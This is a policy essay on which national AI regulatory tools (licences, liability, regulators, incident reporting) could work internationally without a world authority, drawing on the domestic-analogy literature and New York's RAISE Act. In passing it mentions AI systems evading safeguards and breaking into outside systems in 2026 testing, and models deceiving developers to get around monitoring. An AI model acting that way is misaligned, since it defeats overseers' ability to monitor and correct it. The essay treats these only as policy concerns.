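# Transferring National AI Regulation to International Governance: Which Instruments Survive Without a World Authority

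## What national AI regulation does and what the world lacks

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) mostly with tools they already use on airlines, drug makers and banks. They require licences and reports, make companies pay for the damage they cause, and set up agencies to oversee these rules. Since 2023, scholars, company heads and political leaders have proposed using the same tools internationally. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), for example, proposes extending "a standards, licensing, and liability regime" to the global level. Inside a country, these tools work because the government can make people comply. No world authority can do the same to governments. How much of each tool survives internationally therefore depends on how much it relied on a government to enforce it.

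The proposals mostly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and those close behind them. A general-purpose model can write software, translate a contract and answer a question about chemistry, while a narrow one does a single job, such as recommending videos. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model partly by its potential danger, as a highly capable foundation model (one that learns from broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The paper's examples of such capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, and evading human control.

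They chose the word "could" deliberately, because many of the precautions they want, such as a risk assessment before release, come before anyone knows whether a particular model is dangerous. If the definition required proof of danger, it would cover the model too late. But including models that only might be dangerous makes the boundary unclear. They suggest starting with the amount of computation used in training, but concede that better data and algorithms also matter and that their definition is not precise enough for regulatory use. The working definition above, which picks out models by rank, is cruder and leaves open which of them are dangerous, but it is good enough for asking what institutions could do about the leading companies.

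### The licence, liability and the regulator

A licence allows its holder to do something that is illegal without one, and the authority that grants it can attach conditions. In 1552 the English Parliament required licences for alehouses to curb "abuses and disorders", an example given in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). If frontier AI were licensed, a developer would have to satisfy the authority before releasing a model, and perhaps before training it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Congress in 2023 for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The Brookings essay is by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American agency that licenses the use of the airwaves. He thinks licensing AI would be a mistake, because licences protect the companies that already hold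 them and because anyone can download and modify freely available models without asking permission. He would keep the safety standards and the agency but drop the licence.

Liability requires whoever causes harm to pay for it, but doesn't require anyone to get permission in advance. A victim sues, and if a court finds the defendant responsible, it orders compensation. Legal systems differ on when the victim must also show that the defendant was careless. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. The precaution reduces the company's expected liability by $20 million, so it is worth buying even if no official knows it exists.

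A regulator is a public agency that writes rules, inspects whether companies follow them, and sanctions those that do not. Anderljung and colleagues think frontier AI needs a process for setting standards, registration and reporting duties that let officials see what developers are doing, and a way to secure compliance, such as a licensing scheme or an authority with power to punish. Company heads have since offered their own designs. According to Tech Policy Press' *The world must decide how to govern AI*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a system in mid-2026 modeled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, in which outside testers would examine every model above a set amount of computation and the government could block releases and levy fines on revenue. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred something like FINRA, the self-regulatory body that oversees American securities brokers.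 FINRA still depends on the state, because federal law requires most brokers to join.

These designs overlap considerably. A regulator usually issues the licences, and a licence may require its holder to carry liability insurance. They are still worth distinguishing because each depends on the state at a different point.

### What a sovereign adds

A sovereign is an authority that can compel everyone in its territory to obey, by force if necessary. In a modern state, this means the government together with its courts and police.

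The most basic thing national regulation adds is jurisdiction that nobody can decline. A company in California is subject to American law whether or not it agrees, for as long as it stays. It can move, but it would then come under another government's jurisdiction and lose whatever it could not take along. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, recount that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, one of the world's leading AI developers, to suspend access to its newest models. They regard the episode as a hasty patch where Congress should have passed a proper law, and the government lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Even so, the government was able to impose the restriction without an AI statute or Anthropic's consent.

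A national government can also search. Inspectors who needed the occupant's permission to enter would learn least about the people with the most to hide, so states give their officials warrants and the power to demand documents and testimony. The former FCC chairman describes vehicles with direction-finding equipment for locating unlicensed broadcasters. One station the agency closed during his tenure was a laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter in the attic of a Brooklyn tenement. Without the vehicles and officers who could enter the attic, broadcasting licences would be close to voluntary.

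Liability depends on the courts, and above all on their power to enforce judgments. If a defendant loses and refuses to pay, the court can seize its bank account or sell its property. In the earlier example, if weaker enforcement let victims collect only a quarter of what the courts awarded them, the $10 million precaution would save the company only $5 million in damages. A company that looked only at its costs would skip it, even though the written law was the same.

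Governments rarely use force against companies, and only as a last resort. Most companies pay their fines because they expect worse if they refuse, because their managers think they should, or out of habit. But if a company ignored the fine, then the court order, and then the order to close, officials could eventually shut it down by force. Disputes rarely get that far, in large part because the company's lawyers know this from the start.

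### No authority above states

Scholars of international relations use the word "anarchy" to mean a system in which no authority can enforce rules on all the members, rather than disorder. States under anarchy still trade, deliver each other's mail and keep a great many agreements. But a wronged state has no one to turn to who is both obliged to act and strong enough to succeed.

The United Nations (UN) does not provide the missing authority. Its Charter rests on the sovereign equality of its members and restricts UN intervention in their domestic affairs. The Security Council can issue binding orders, the closest thing to a power over states, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, and those members include the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction,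 whereas a national court does not need a company's consent to hear a case against it.

States therefore make most of their common rules by treaty. A treaty is a written agreement between states, and under international law it binds only those that consent to it. Many treaties bind a signatory only once it has ratified them, which may require a vote in its legislature. Many also let a state leave after giving notice.

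A treaty on AI would normally reach a company only through national law. If fifty states, including Canada, agreed that AI developers must report serious accidents, Canada would owe the other forty-nine a law requiring those reports. A developer in Toronto would have to report only once Canada had passed that law and a Canadian official could apply it. In some countries judges apply certain treaties directly, because the national constitution lets them. European Union regulations bind companies without further national legislation because the member states gave the Union that power by treaty, but it still relies on their authorities to collect a fine from a company that will not pay.

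Existing international bodies mostly accept this arrangement. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, points to the organisations that set standards for civil aviation, for shipping and against money laundering. They assess whether governments regulate companies properly. They do not inspect the companies, which they leave to national regulators and markets. Trager would build an AI body in the same way. He notes that it could find out whether the United States requires developers to report incidents by reading American laws and executive orders, without sending anyone to California. It would be harder to check whether American officials apply them. International inspectors do visit nuclear sites under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they can do so because the state concerned has agreed to admit them.

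### Companies have a sovereign and states do not

National governments can exercise power over frontier AI developers because every developer has offices, staff, bank accounts and computers in some country. The government there can license the developer, inspect it, let its victims sue it, or close it. A government that has not done so may lack the necessary law or the will to pass it, but it does not need a world authority to act. The world lacks an authority over states that could make the United States or China regulate its own companies when it would rather not.

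Calls for international action often conflate national and international regulation. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the companies that build AI must be held accountable. He said that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust because "we acted to hold their makers to account". But the officials who ground an aircraft or withdraw a medicine are mostly national officials, backed by the authority of a state. These cases are good grounds for regulating AI companies, but they give much less reason to think that an international body could do it.

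National regulation is not enough because the effects of AI cross borders. Trager and colleagues give several reasons why they do. People in one country can use a model that runs in another, thieves may copy a model and take it elsewhere, and someone could release a pathogen far from where an AI system helped to design it. Victims abroad then depend on a government that is not theirs. Competition can also push firms and states into risks that they would otherwise avoid. A government that imposes strict rules may see its companies lose business to foreign rivals, so each government has some reason to wait for the others. Guterres warned of this in September 2026, when he spoke against "a race to the bottom on AI safety", as reported in Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*.

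A government's power over its own companies can even make a treaty less attractive. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through an international agreement when it can choose to regulate at home. It also argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to its developers' training processes and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Trager is also pessimistic about a binding treaty between the two countries on the pace of development, at least for now. He is more hopeful about a standards body, which he expects both would probably join, especially if their trading partners did. The disagreement is largely about what could persuade governments to change their minds, since no authority can overrule them.

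The scheme does not cover a state that builds AI for its own military or intelligence services. The state is then both developer and sovereign, so no higher authority can refuse it a licence or make it pay damages. Trager and colleagues leave such systems out of their plan and expect progress on them to be slow.

### From the calls of 2023 to those of 2026

The idea of an international authority for AI became prominent in 2023, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres and several leading AI companies called for international governance. Trager and colleagues collected that year's calls and found that even the people making them had only "nascent ideas" about what would be feasible. By March 2024 the search for a single global institution had faded, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), and many observers expected a set of overlapping bodies to emerge. The UN set up a scientific panel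 and a forum for discussion, but neither has power over states or companies. Interest in something stronger revived in 2026 after AI systems got around safeguards in testing and broke into outside computer systems. On 21 September, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The call is not binding, and the United States and China did not sign it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. Two months later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres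 calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

Anyone who wants to turn such a call into a working design, or to judge someone else's, has to start by asking whether an institution's success within states is evidence that a similar one would work between them, an inference scholars call the domestic analogy. The next step is to identify which parts of national regimes depend on a sovereign, and then to ask what could replace the sovereign's punishments. The main candidate is exclusion from benefits that a state wants. After that, it makes sense to examine each tool in turn, starting with reporting and inspection, then licensing, liability and the regulator. The law of one large market may achieve some of the same results without a treaty. Judging which tools survive also requires working out how a design would cope with states that refuse to join, cheat or leave.

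## Testing the argument from life within states to relations between states

The usual definition of the domestic analogy comes from one of its critics, Hedley Bull. His *Society and Anarchy in International Relations* (1966) described it as an argument from the experience of individuals in a society to the experience of states. On this view, individuals need a common power over them to live in peace, so states need one too, and the world should reproduce "the institutions of domestic society" on a global scale. The argument is old and popular. *Domestic analogy in proposals for world order, 1814-1945* (Suganami, 1985) begins with a remark by Hans Morgenthau, an influential American scholar of international politics, that applying domestic legal experience to international law was "the main stock in trade of modern international thought".

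Most AI proposals would copy a single domestic institution, such as a licensing authority, rather than create a world government, but they may still rely on the same inference. Suganami (1989), in *The range and types of the domestic analogy*, defines the analogy broadly enough to cover these smaller transfers. Someone reasons by the domestic analogy if they presume that a claim that holds within states, but that nobody has yet confirmed between them, also holds between them because the two settings are alike in other ways. This presumption is a reasonable starting point as long as evidence can overturn it.

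### An analogy and a deduction

James Lorimer, a nineteenth-century professor of law at Edinburgh, wanted an international government with a legislature, courts and an executive. Suganami reduces his case to two premises and a conclusion, which run roughly as follows:

1. Experience everywhere shows that individuals cannot live together in good order without a government that makes laws, judges disputes and enforces the results.
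2. States are like individuals.
3. Therefore states cannot live together in good order without a government that does the same.

The first premise is a generalisation from experience, so a counterexample could refute it. Bull noted that some stateless societies have kept tolerable order. Even if the first premise is true, the conclusion also depends on the second, that states resemble individuals in whatever respect makes individuals need a government. Lorimer conceded that someone might one day invent a less burdensome safeguard, such as a self-adjusting balance of power, but he thought the known alternatives, including free trade, had proved unsatisfactory.

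The "experience everywhere" cited in such arguments is often experience of one country. Lorimer's international parliament followed the basic structure of the English one. William Ladd, who founded the American Peace Society, built his plan on the separation of powers, and former US president William Taft wanted a world court modelled on the US Supreme Court. Suganami found that most of the planners he studied relied on a single country's experience in this way.

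He contrasts Lorimer with Charles Manning, who helped to found international relations as an academic subject in Britain and distrusted the analogy. In a lecture in Geneva in 1935, Manning announced that "for once" he would accept it. His argument was this:

1. A social system works only if enough of its members are willing at least to tolerate it.
2. The "collective system", by which states of that period hoped to keep the peace together, is a social system.
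3. Therefore it works only if enough states are willing at least to tolerate it.

According to Suganami, Manning had no need to apologise, because the argument is a deduction and not an analogy. "Enough" here means enough to make the system work, so the first premise cannot be false. The premise applies to systems of states as directly as to systems of people, so nobody has to assume that a state is like a person.

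Both kinds of claim appear in debates about AI. "An AI treaty will fail unless enough governments are willing to live with it" is a claim of Manning's kind. It is true, but it does not help anyone choose between a treaty with inspectors and one without. An example of Lorimer's kind is "Drug makers behave because an agency can shut them down, so governments will behave if an agency can penalise them", which favours a particular design but may well be wrong.

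### Order among states and problems inside them

An international institution can resemble a domestic one without depending on the analogy. Suganami separates proposals by their purpose. An international police force has what he calls an *international* purpose, because it keeps order among states. An international agency that planned economies to reduce unemployment would have a *cross-national* purpose, because it would aim to help people in many countries at once. Since unemployment happens to people and not to states, the agency's supporters could argue for moving control of the problem from the national level to a higher one without treating the state as a person.

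Suganami distinguishes domestic matters from international ones by asking who enjoys the result. Only people can enjoy having a job, whereas states can be said, loosely, to enjoy order in their dealings with each other. By this test, employment remains a domestic matter even when states regulate it by treaty.

By this test, a body that licensed AI companies would be cross-national, because it would control companies and protect people. Its supporters would have to make an ordinary causal claim, that licensing works better at a higher level, perhaps because the effects of AI cross borders. But a body that fined the United States for failing to license American developers would be treating a state as a national regulator treats a company. This relies on the analogy itself, and it needs Lorimer's second premise.

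In the middle of the twentieth century, several writers wanted international economic planning partly because they thought it would remove the economic causes of war. Suganami finds that their reasoning rested on a theory about what causes wars, not on an analogy between states and persons. Similarly, someone who argued that licensing AI companies would calm the rivalry between the United States and China would need evidence about rivalry, but would not need to show that states resemble persons.

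An institution with a cross-national purpose can still be hard to build. An international agency that licensed companies directly would be of a type that Suganami places between a league of independent states and a world state. In this type, international bodies control what citizens do in a limited field, in place of national governments. Each government would have to hand over that control and continue to respect the transfer. If one told its companies to ignore the agency, the agency would have to give way or find someone to compel that government, which would bring back the problem of punishing states.

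The aviation and shipping bodies that Trager takes as models deal with both individuals and states, since they serve passengers and crews but assess governments. Assessing a government does not require the analogy between life within states and relations between states, but penalising it from above does. Other states can instead shut the offender out of the benefits of cooperation, a practice known as outcasting, which requires no authority above them.

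### Five positions on world order

Suganami (1989), in *The domestic analogy and world order proposals*, sorts proposals made since the early nineteenth century into five positions. In his earlier thesis, he labels most of these positions differently but gives a verdict on each.

The *legal school* would keep sovereign states and give them some of the institutions of a state, in the fullest version a court, a legislature and an executive. Suganami judges each institution separately. He advises against compulsory jurisdiction, a court's power to hear a case without the accused state's consent, at least under the political conditions of his time. He relies on Morgenthau, who imagined the United States and the Soviet Union disagreeing over the exchange rate for their diplomats. A court can settle this if the two governments treat it as a separate matter. But if they have made it a test of strength,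 or if a dispute concerns the balance of power itself, one side probably wants to overturn the existing law, and a ruling under that law will not satisfy it. A quarrel between Washington and Beijing over an undeclared AI training run could easily be such a dispute. The lawyer John Westlake also argued that an arbitration treaty between unfriendly states can do harm, because if one state ignores it, the other can accuse it of bad faith on top of the original quarrel.

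Suganami is more favorable to the legal ban on the use of force. States will sometimes break it, and he concedes that attempts to enforce it have largely failed, but he thinks it is unrealistic to suppose that it has no effect on them. So a rule can be worth having without an enforcer, even though a court with compulsory powers may not be.

He is most critical of collective enforcement. For it to work, every member must be ready to act quickly against any offender, even against its own interests. No member can be far stronger than the rest, and no two can have a special friendship or enmity. It must also be fairly easy to tell who broke the rule. He thinks these conditions are almost impossible to meet, and they look no easier to meet for AI, where two rival powers lead and a violation might be a computation inside a data centre.

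The history of the United Nations suggests that an international institution can look more like a government than its predecessor and still be less able to act. The UN's founders wanted member states to place armed forces at the disposal of the Security Council, and they created a Military Staff Committee to plan their use. In April 1947 the committee reported that it could not agree on what the permanent members should contribute, and by August 1948 it had all but stopped working. The founders had also moved closer to domestic government by letting the Council take binding decisions without unanimity, but in return the great powers got a veto. James Brierly, a British international lawyer, thought this arrangement was worse than the League of Nations. He wrote that the League's scheme might have worked, but that the new one could not work when there was a real threat to peace.

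The *diplomatic school* opposes most of this copying. Its members trust practices they regard as native to relations between states, such as diplomacy, neutrality and even war. Suganami values the school's members as a check on careless borrowing but finds them prone to dogma. Some of them insisted that a legal ban on force makes quarrelling states more stubborn, a claim for which he could find no evidence.

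*Democratic confederalists* want a union of states whose assembly answers to national parliaments rather than to foreign ministries. Suganami thinks this can suit peoples who already have a strong sense of unity, as in the European Communities of the 1980s, but he considers it unsuitable or premature for the whole world.

*Federalists* would merge the states into one. In his view they assume too readily that institutions which work in a country would work for the planet, and they underrate how much sovereign states can cooperate. They also have trouble explaining how the merger would happen, because if governments guard their independence too jealously to cooperate, it is hard to see why they would agree to give it up altogether. A world state would not necessarily end large-scale violence either, since it could have a civil war.

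*Welfare internationalists* prefer separate institutions for separate problems in people's lives, each with whatever members and powers the problem requires. Their position holds up best, partly because their purposes are cross-national and much of the dispute over the analogy does not apply to them. Its weakness is that it offers no way to determine which problems states can usefully tackle together, or what form an institution should take, so states have to proceed by trial and error. David Mitrany, a leading advocate, expected such cooperation to gradually weaken national loyalties and bring peace, but Suganami found that nobody had fully tested this.

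An international body for AI safety standards would be closest to this last position. Suganami's favourable verdict therefore gives some support to such a body, but not to any powers it might have over a government that stopped taking part.

### How far states resemble persons

Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher whose reasoning underlies the analogy, accepted only half of it. He argued that people without a government live in constant fear of one another and escape by submitting to a sovereign. His best example of this fear was kings, who face each other like gladiators with their weapons pointed. But he never proposed a sovereign over the kings. In *Leviathan* (1651), he explained that rulers who arm in this way also protect their subjects' work, which spares those subjects the misery of individuals without a government.

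Grewal, in *The Domestic Analogy Revisited* (2016), thinks Hobbes had a further reason for not proposing a world sovereign. In a "well-ordered commonwealth", which people set up by consent to settle their disputes, citizens stop fearing one another and their passions cool. Hobbes expected such a state to have little appetite for wars of aggression, which he likened to gambling because most who try it lose. On this reading, good government at home would also bring peace abroad, making a world sovereign unnecessary. Grewal rejects the simpler explanation that Hobbes could not imagine a world state, since every educated European of his day knew of Rome's claim to universal rule. He admits that he had to infer part of this theory, because Hobbes implied it more often than he stated it.

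Bull (1981), in *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, draws nearly the opposite lesson, that all-powerful sovereigns at home make peace between countries harder. If Hobbes, as Grewal reads him, is right and the point carries over to AI, the best protection might be for each government to regulate its own developers well, with no authority above it. The weakness of this idea is that competition between states can push even a well-ordered state to loosen its AI rules.

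Bull accepted that states live in anarchy but thought they could bear it better than individuals could. Suganami sets out his four reasons:

- A state can protect farming, trade and learning inside its borders even while it arms against its neighbours.
- It does not have all the weaknesses of a human body.
- States differ greatly in strength, so a great power has much less to fear than a small one, whereas in Hobbes's state of nature even the weakest person has a fair chance of killing the strongest.
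- States can manage with far less economic cooperation than individuals.

Suganami complains that Bull never makes clear who should find the anarchy bearable. Bull's first reason is about the lives of people and the others are about the "lives" of states, and a word like "vulnerable" means something different for a state than for a person. The complaint is a fair one, since a state can survive a war that kills millions of its citizens. Of Bull's four reasons, the difference in strength seems the most relevant to AI. The two leading countries stayed out of the September 2026 call for international control, while many weaker ones signed it. That is roughly what one would expect if the strongest states feel the least need for a common authority.

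The best case for the other side is that some dangers now threaten every state. According to Grewal, Morgenthau came to support a world state because of the danger of nuclear war. The philosopher Martin Bertman has argued that self-preservation, Hobbes's own reason for forming states, now justifies a world government. A large nuclear war could destroy the strongest country along with the weakest, which removes much of the inequality that Bull relied on. A pathogen designed with the help of AI might do the same. Bull also observed that people form states partly to defend themselves against outsiders, and that mankind has no outside enemy to unite it. An AI system that escaped human control would come closer to being such an enemy than anything he discussed.

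Still, a shared danger supports only the claim that states, like individuals, need protection, not that what protects individuals would work on states. Leonard Woolf, a British supporter of the League, thought that preventing war was not essentially different from preventing duels or cock-fighting, and that 4,000 years of government had taught people how to do such things. The political scientist Inis Claude replied that catching individual robbers is not a government's main task, and that dealing with powerful organised groups, often by bargaining, is harder. Suganami sides with Claude. No police force can arrest a nuclear power the way a few officers can arrest a murderer. Any lesson from domestic history would come from how some countries avoided civil war.

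### The laws that bind governments at home

Constitutional law is a large body of domestic rules with no higher enforcer. A constitution forbids the government to do certain things, but the government controls the police and the army. In *Law for States*, Goldsmith and Levinson (2009) argue that constitutional law has the same features that make people doubt international law. It has no central legislature to keep its meaning up to date, and courts cannot always settle that meaning for good. Nobody is ready to force powerful politicians to accept an unpopular ruling. Constitutional law also limits what a sovereign people may do on the ground that they, or their ancestors, once agreed to it.

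Goldsmith and Levinson therefore draw the main line in a new place, between law that governs states and law that a state applies to private persons and companies. They call the first "public law", which includes both international and constitutional law, and the second "ordinary domestic law". They argue only that anyone who holds the doubts about international law should hold them about constitutions too, and they do not try to settle how serious those doubts are.

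This affects which domestic laws a treaty designer should use as a model. The laws on aircraft and medicines are ordinary domestic law, made for companies. A treaty that obliged the United States to control its AI companies would be more like a constitution, and its drafters could learn more from studying why presidents usually obey courts that command no troops than from studying those laws. *Law for Leviathan* (Levinson, 2024) suggests that international lawyers have thought harder about this problem than constitutional lawyers have.

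The comparison is encouraging only up to a point. Constitutional courts can hear cases against their own governments and interpret the rules with some authority, and an official who defies them still has to live among fellow citizens bound by the same constitution. A government that breaks an AI treaty, by contrast, is accountable mostly to people in other countries.

### Questions for a proposal that says "as we do at home"

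1. Would the rule govern companies or states? If companies, which government will make them obey, and what happens if it stops?
2. In what respect must states resemble people or companies for the institution to work? A shared danger is not enough if the institution depends on being able to seize property or lock someone up.
3. What would happen if the strongest member refused to comply?
4. Would the rule do some good even if nobody enforced it, or would breaking it only add a second quarrel to the first?
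5. Whose home is the model, and what kept the institution working there?
6. Have states already tried something similar with each other, and how did it go?

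## Taking a national regime apart to find what depends on a sovereign

Many parts of a national AI law can stay national. For example, a country can act alone to limit how its schools use chatbots, and it loses little if its neighbours choose differently. A designer should therefore check whether a rule needs to apply internationally before working out how it would function without a sovereign.

Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, suggest four factors that give states a reason to govern something together:

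- *Cross-border externalities*: the harm falls partly on people outside the country where the developer built the system.
- *Regulatory arbitrage*: companies can move to escape strict rules.
- *Uneven governance capacity*: some governments lack the staff or institutions to deal with the problem themselves.
- *Interoperability*: incompatible national rules split markets or make safety measures less effective.

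They applied these factors to nine policy areas. Internationalising had strong benefits in five: overseeing companies that rent out computing power, tracing where content came from, testing models, monitoring incidents and managing risk. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, tracing training data, distributing chips and reducing bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same factors but also lists costs of coordination, including long negotiations, less room for countries to experiment, and rules that fit local conditions less well. Given these costs, a rule should stay national unless at least one factor clearly applies.

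Three of the four reasons apply well to incident reporting. A flaw that causes an accident in one country probably exists in every copy of the model abroad, so other countries gain from hearing about it. Countries also differ in their capacity to report. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Rules differ too. California gives developers 15 days to report, and New York will give them 72 hours. Arbitrage seems a weaker reason here, because filing a report is too small a burden to make a company move.

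The factors also help predict how hard an agreement would be to keep. States that settle on a common reporting form have little reason to abandon it, and a government that lacks capacity needs money and training more than threats. Externalities and arbitrage are harder to deal with, because a state can gain by letting its companies put foreigners at risk or by attracting companies that want looser rules. Agreements on those two problems are the most likely to need a substitute for the sovereign.

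### Writing a rule as a chain

*Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2011) describes an enforcement chain, in which a rule of conduct is followed by other rules, each applying when someone breaks the one before it. Hathaway and Shapiro devised it to answer sceptics who think international law is not really law because it has no police, but it also makes a good checklist for anyone designing a regime.

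Their main example is parking. The rule of conduct requires a driver to put money in the meter. If she doesn't, a *primary enforcement rule* requires her to pay a ticket. If she ignores the ticket, *secondary enforcement rules* require or allow other people to act against her. The police may seize her car, or her employer may have to withhold part of her wages. An employer who refuses may also face a fine, and officials may eventually enter the premises and take the money.

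An enforcement chain can branch, but even in a national regime, every branch ends with people whom no further rule compels. There may be a legal way to make an employer withhold wages, for example, but none to make the police seize cars. The chain works because these people usually do their jobs. The designer of an international chain needs to know who the equivalent people would be and whether they would act.

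The procedure has four steps:

1. Write down the rule of conduct and whom it binds.
2. Write down how anyone would learn that this party had broken it. Hathaway and Shapiro's chain consists only of rules, but the enforcement rules are useless until someone finds a violation.
3. Write down what happens next and who has to do it, and continue until nothing further follows.
4. For each link, ask who must be compelled: a company by its own state, a foreign company, or a state.

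A state can compel a company under its own authority more easily than a foreign one, for which it may have to rely on the company's wish to sell in its market or on help from another government. A link that requires someone to compel a state needs a substitute for the sovereign.

### New York's 72-hour rule

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report any "critical safety incident". Examples are a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The chain runs as follows:

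1. **Duty.** The developer must report the incident within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe so, which means that it can't buy time by putting off a conclusion. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.
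2. **Finding.** Someone has to discover that a developer kept quiet. The office reviews developers' reports and may also review reports from the public. The Act does not require outside audits or protect whistleblowers, and it does not give the office a power to search.
3. **Fine.** The state's attorney general may sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.
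4. **Judgment.** A court decides whether the developer broke the rule and how much it owes.
5. **Seizure.** If the developer still won't pay, officers acting for the court can take the money.

The RAISE Act relies on New York's general law on lawsuits and debts for the fifth link and most of the fourth, as the state's other statutes do. A treaty that copied the Act word for word would therefore include the fine but not the means of making anyone pay it.

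Writing out the chain also shows where the Act is weak even within New York. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the attorney general can seek these fines only from "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, so the Act has no means of enforcing the duty against smaller ones. The Act also forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. This resembles a licence requirement, but the Act creates no power to order a developer that hasn't filed to stop operating. The penalty is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any fees owed.

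The size of the fine matters as well. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline but cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Even for the smallest company that counts as large, a first fine is now at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The chain is complete, but a company that considered only its costs might still prefer to hide an embarrassing incident.

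New York is not fully sovereign either. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"*. If a federal court struck down the RAISE Act, New York would have to accept the ruling, whereas the United States has no such authority above it.

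### The same rule with a state at fault

The RAISE Act does not try to bind governments. It defines a "person", and therefore a developer, as an individual or a nongovernmental body, and it excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. A treaty that used the same words but replaced "developer" with "state" would require a government running its own frontier model to report incidents to an international office.

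The duty would survive, but only for states that had agreed to it. Finding a breach would be much harder because foreign inspectors could not enter a government data centre without permission. The office would depend on leaks, other countries' intelligence services and the government's own honesty. The treaty could set a fine and another state could demand it, but a court would need the accused state's consent to hear the case. Seizure would fail almost completely, since courts generally cannot seize property that a foreign state uses for public purposes, such as an embassy or a warship.

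Most proposals would instead have each state impose the rule on its own companies, which creates two chains. The chain that binds the company stays whole, because a national court and national officers can enforce the rule. The second chain binds the state, which must pass the law, apply it and share the reports it receives. If officials quietly decided not to fine a favoured company, the second chain would break at the same links as before.

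A designer should therefore place as many obligations as possible in the company's chain rather than the state's. If a treaty provides that "each party shall require its developers to report within 72 hours, and shall forward the reports," a government could fail to impose the requirement or fail to forward the reports. If developers sent their reports to the national regulator and the international office at the same time, governments would not have to forward them. New York already uses this approach domestically. New York's office can let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of its own, as long as they send it a copy of each report when they send the original to the federal government.

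### Other laws, feature by feature

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 according to the law firm Alston & Bird, is the law most similar to New York's Act. Illinois's SB 315 adds safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The European Union's AI Act and China's 2023 measures on generative AI services go further, because officials can act to remove a model or service from the market. The table gives examples of each feature and considers what would happen to it if a state were at fault.

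| Feature | Examples | If a state is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | California and New York require them from large developers | Anyone can check that a government has published one, but not that it follows it |
| Incident reports | New York: 72 hours. California: 15 days. EU: without undue delay. China: providers report illegal content they discover | The state has to report on itself |
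| Audits and outside assessment | Illinois: yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. China: a security assessment for services that could sway public opinion | Auditors need the state's permission and lose access if it changes its mind |
| Whistleblower protection | California; the EU, through its general whistleblower law | The state that should protect the informant may prosecute her |
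| Fines | New York: up to $1 million, then $3 million. California: up to $1 million per violation. EU: up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A treaty can set the amount, but nobody can collect it by force |
| Withdrawal of a model | EU: the Commission can request it and fine a provider that refuses. China: officials can order a provider to suspend its service | Nobody can switch off a government's model, though other states can refuse to use it |

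Similar features can differ greatly in strength. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the highest EU fine would be €600 million, hundreds of times New York's limit for a first violation.

Whistleblower protection needs no inspectors, but it still depends on a sovereign, because it works through a court that can stop an employer from punishing an employee or make the employer compensate her. An engineer who revealed her government's secret training run would be breaking the law in most countries, and an international office could do little for her unless another country took her in. Published frameworks depend much less on a sovereign, but they are weak evidence because a false one is as easy to publish as a true one. New York deals with this by making materially false statements punishable, which again depends on a court and its officers.

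### Two common errors

One error is to copy a domestic rule into a treaty without its sanction and still expect the compliance that the sanction produced at home. A treaty can sensibly omit sanctions where states have little reason to cheat, as with a common reporting form. Belfield (2024) avoids this error in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He proposes that an international agency certify each country's AI regulation, and that countries without a certificate be unable to import the most advanced chips. He identifies the governments of chip-exporting countries as the enforcers, since they can compel their own manufacturers, but it is uncertain whether they would act, especially against an ally or one another.

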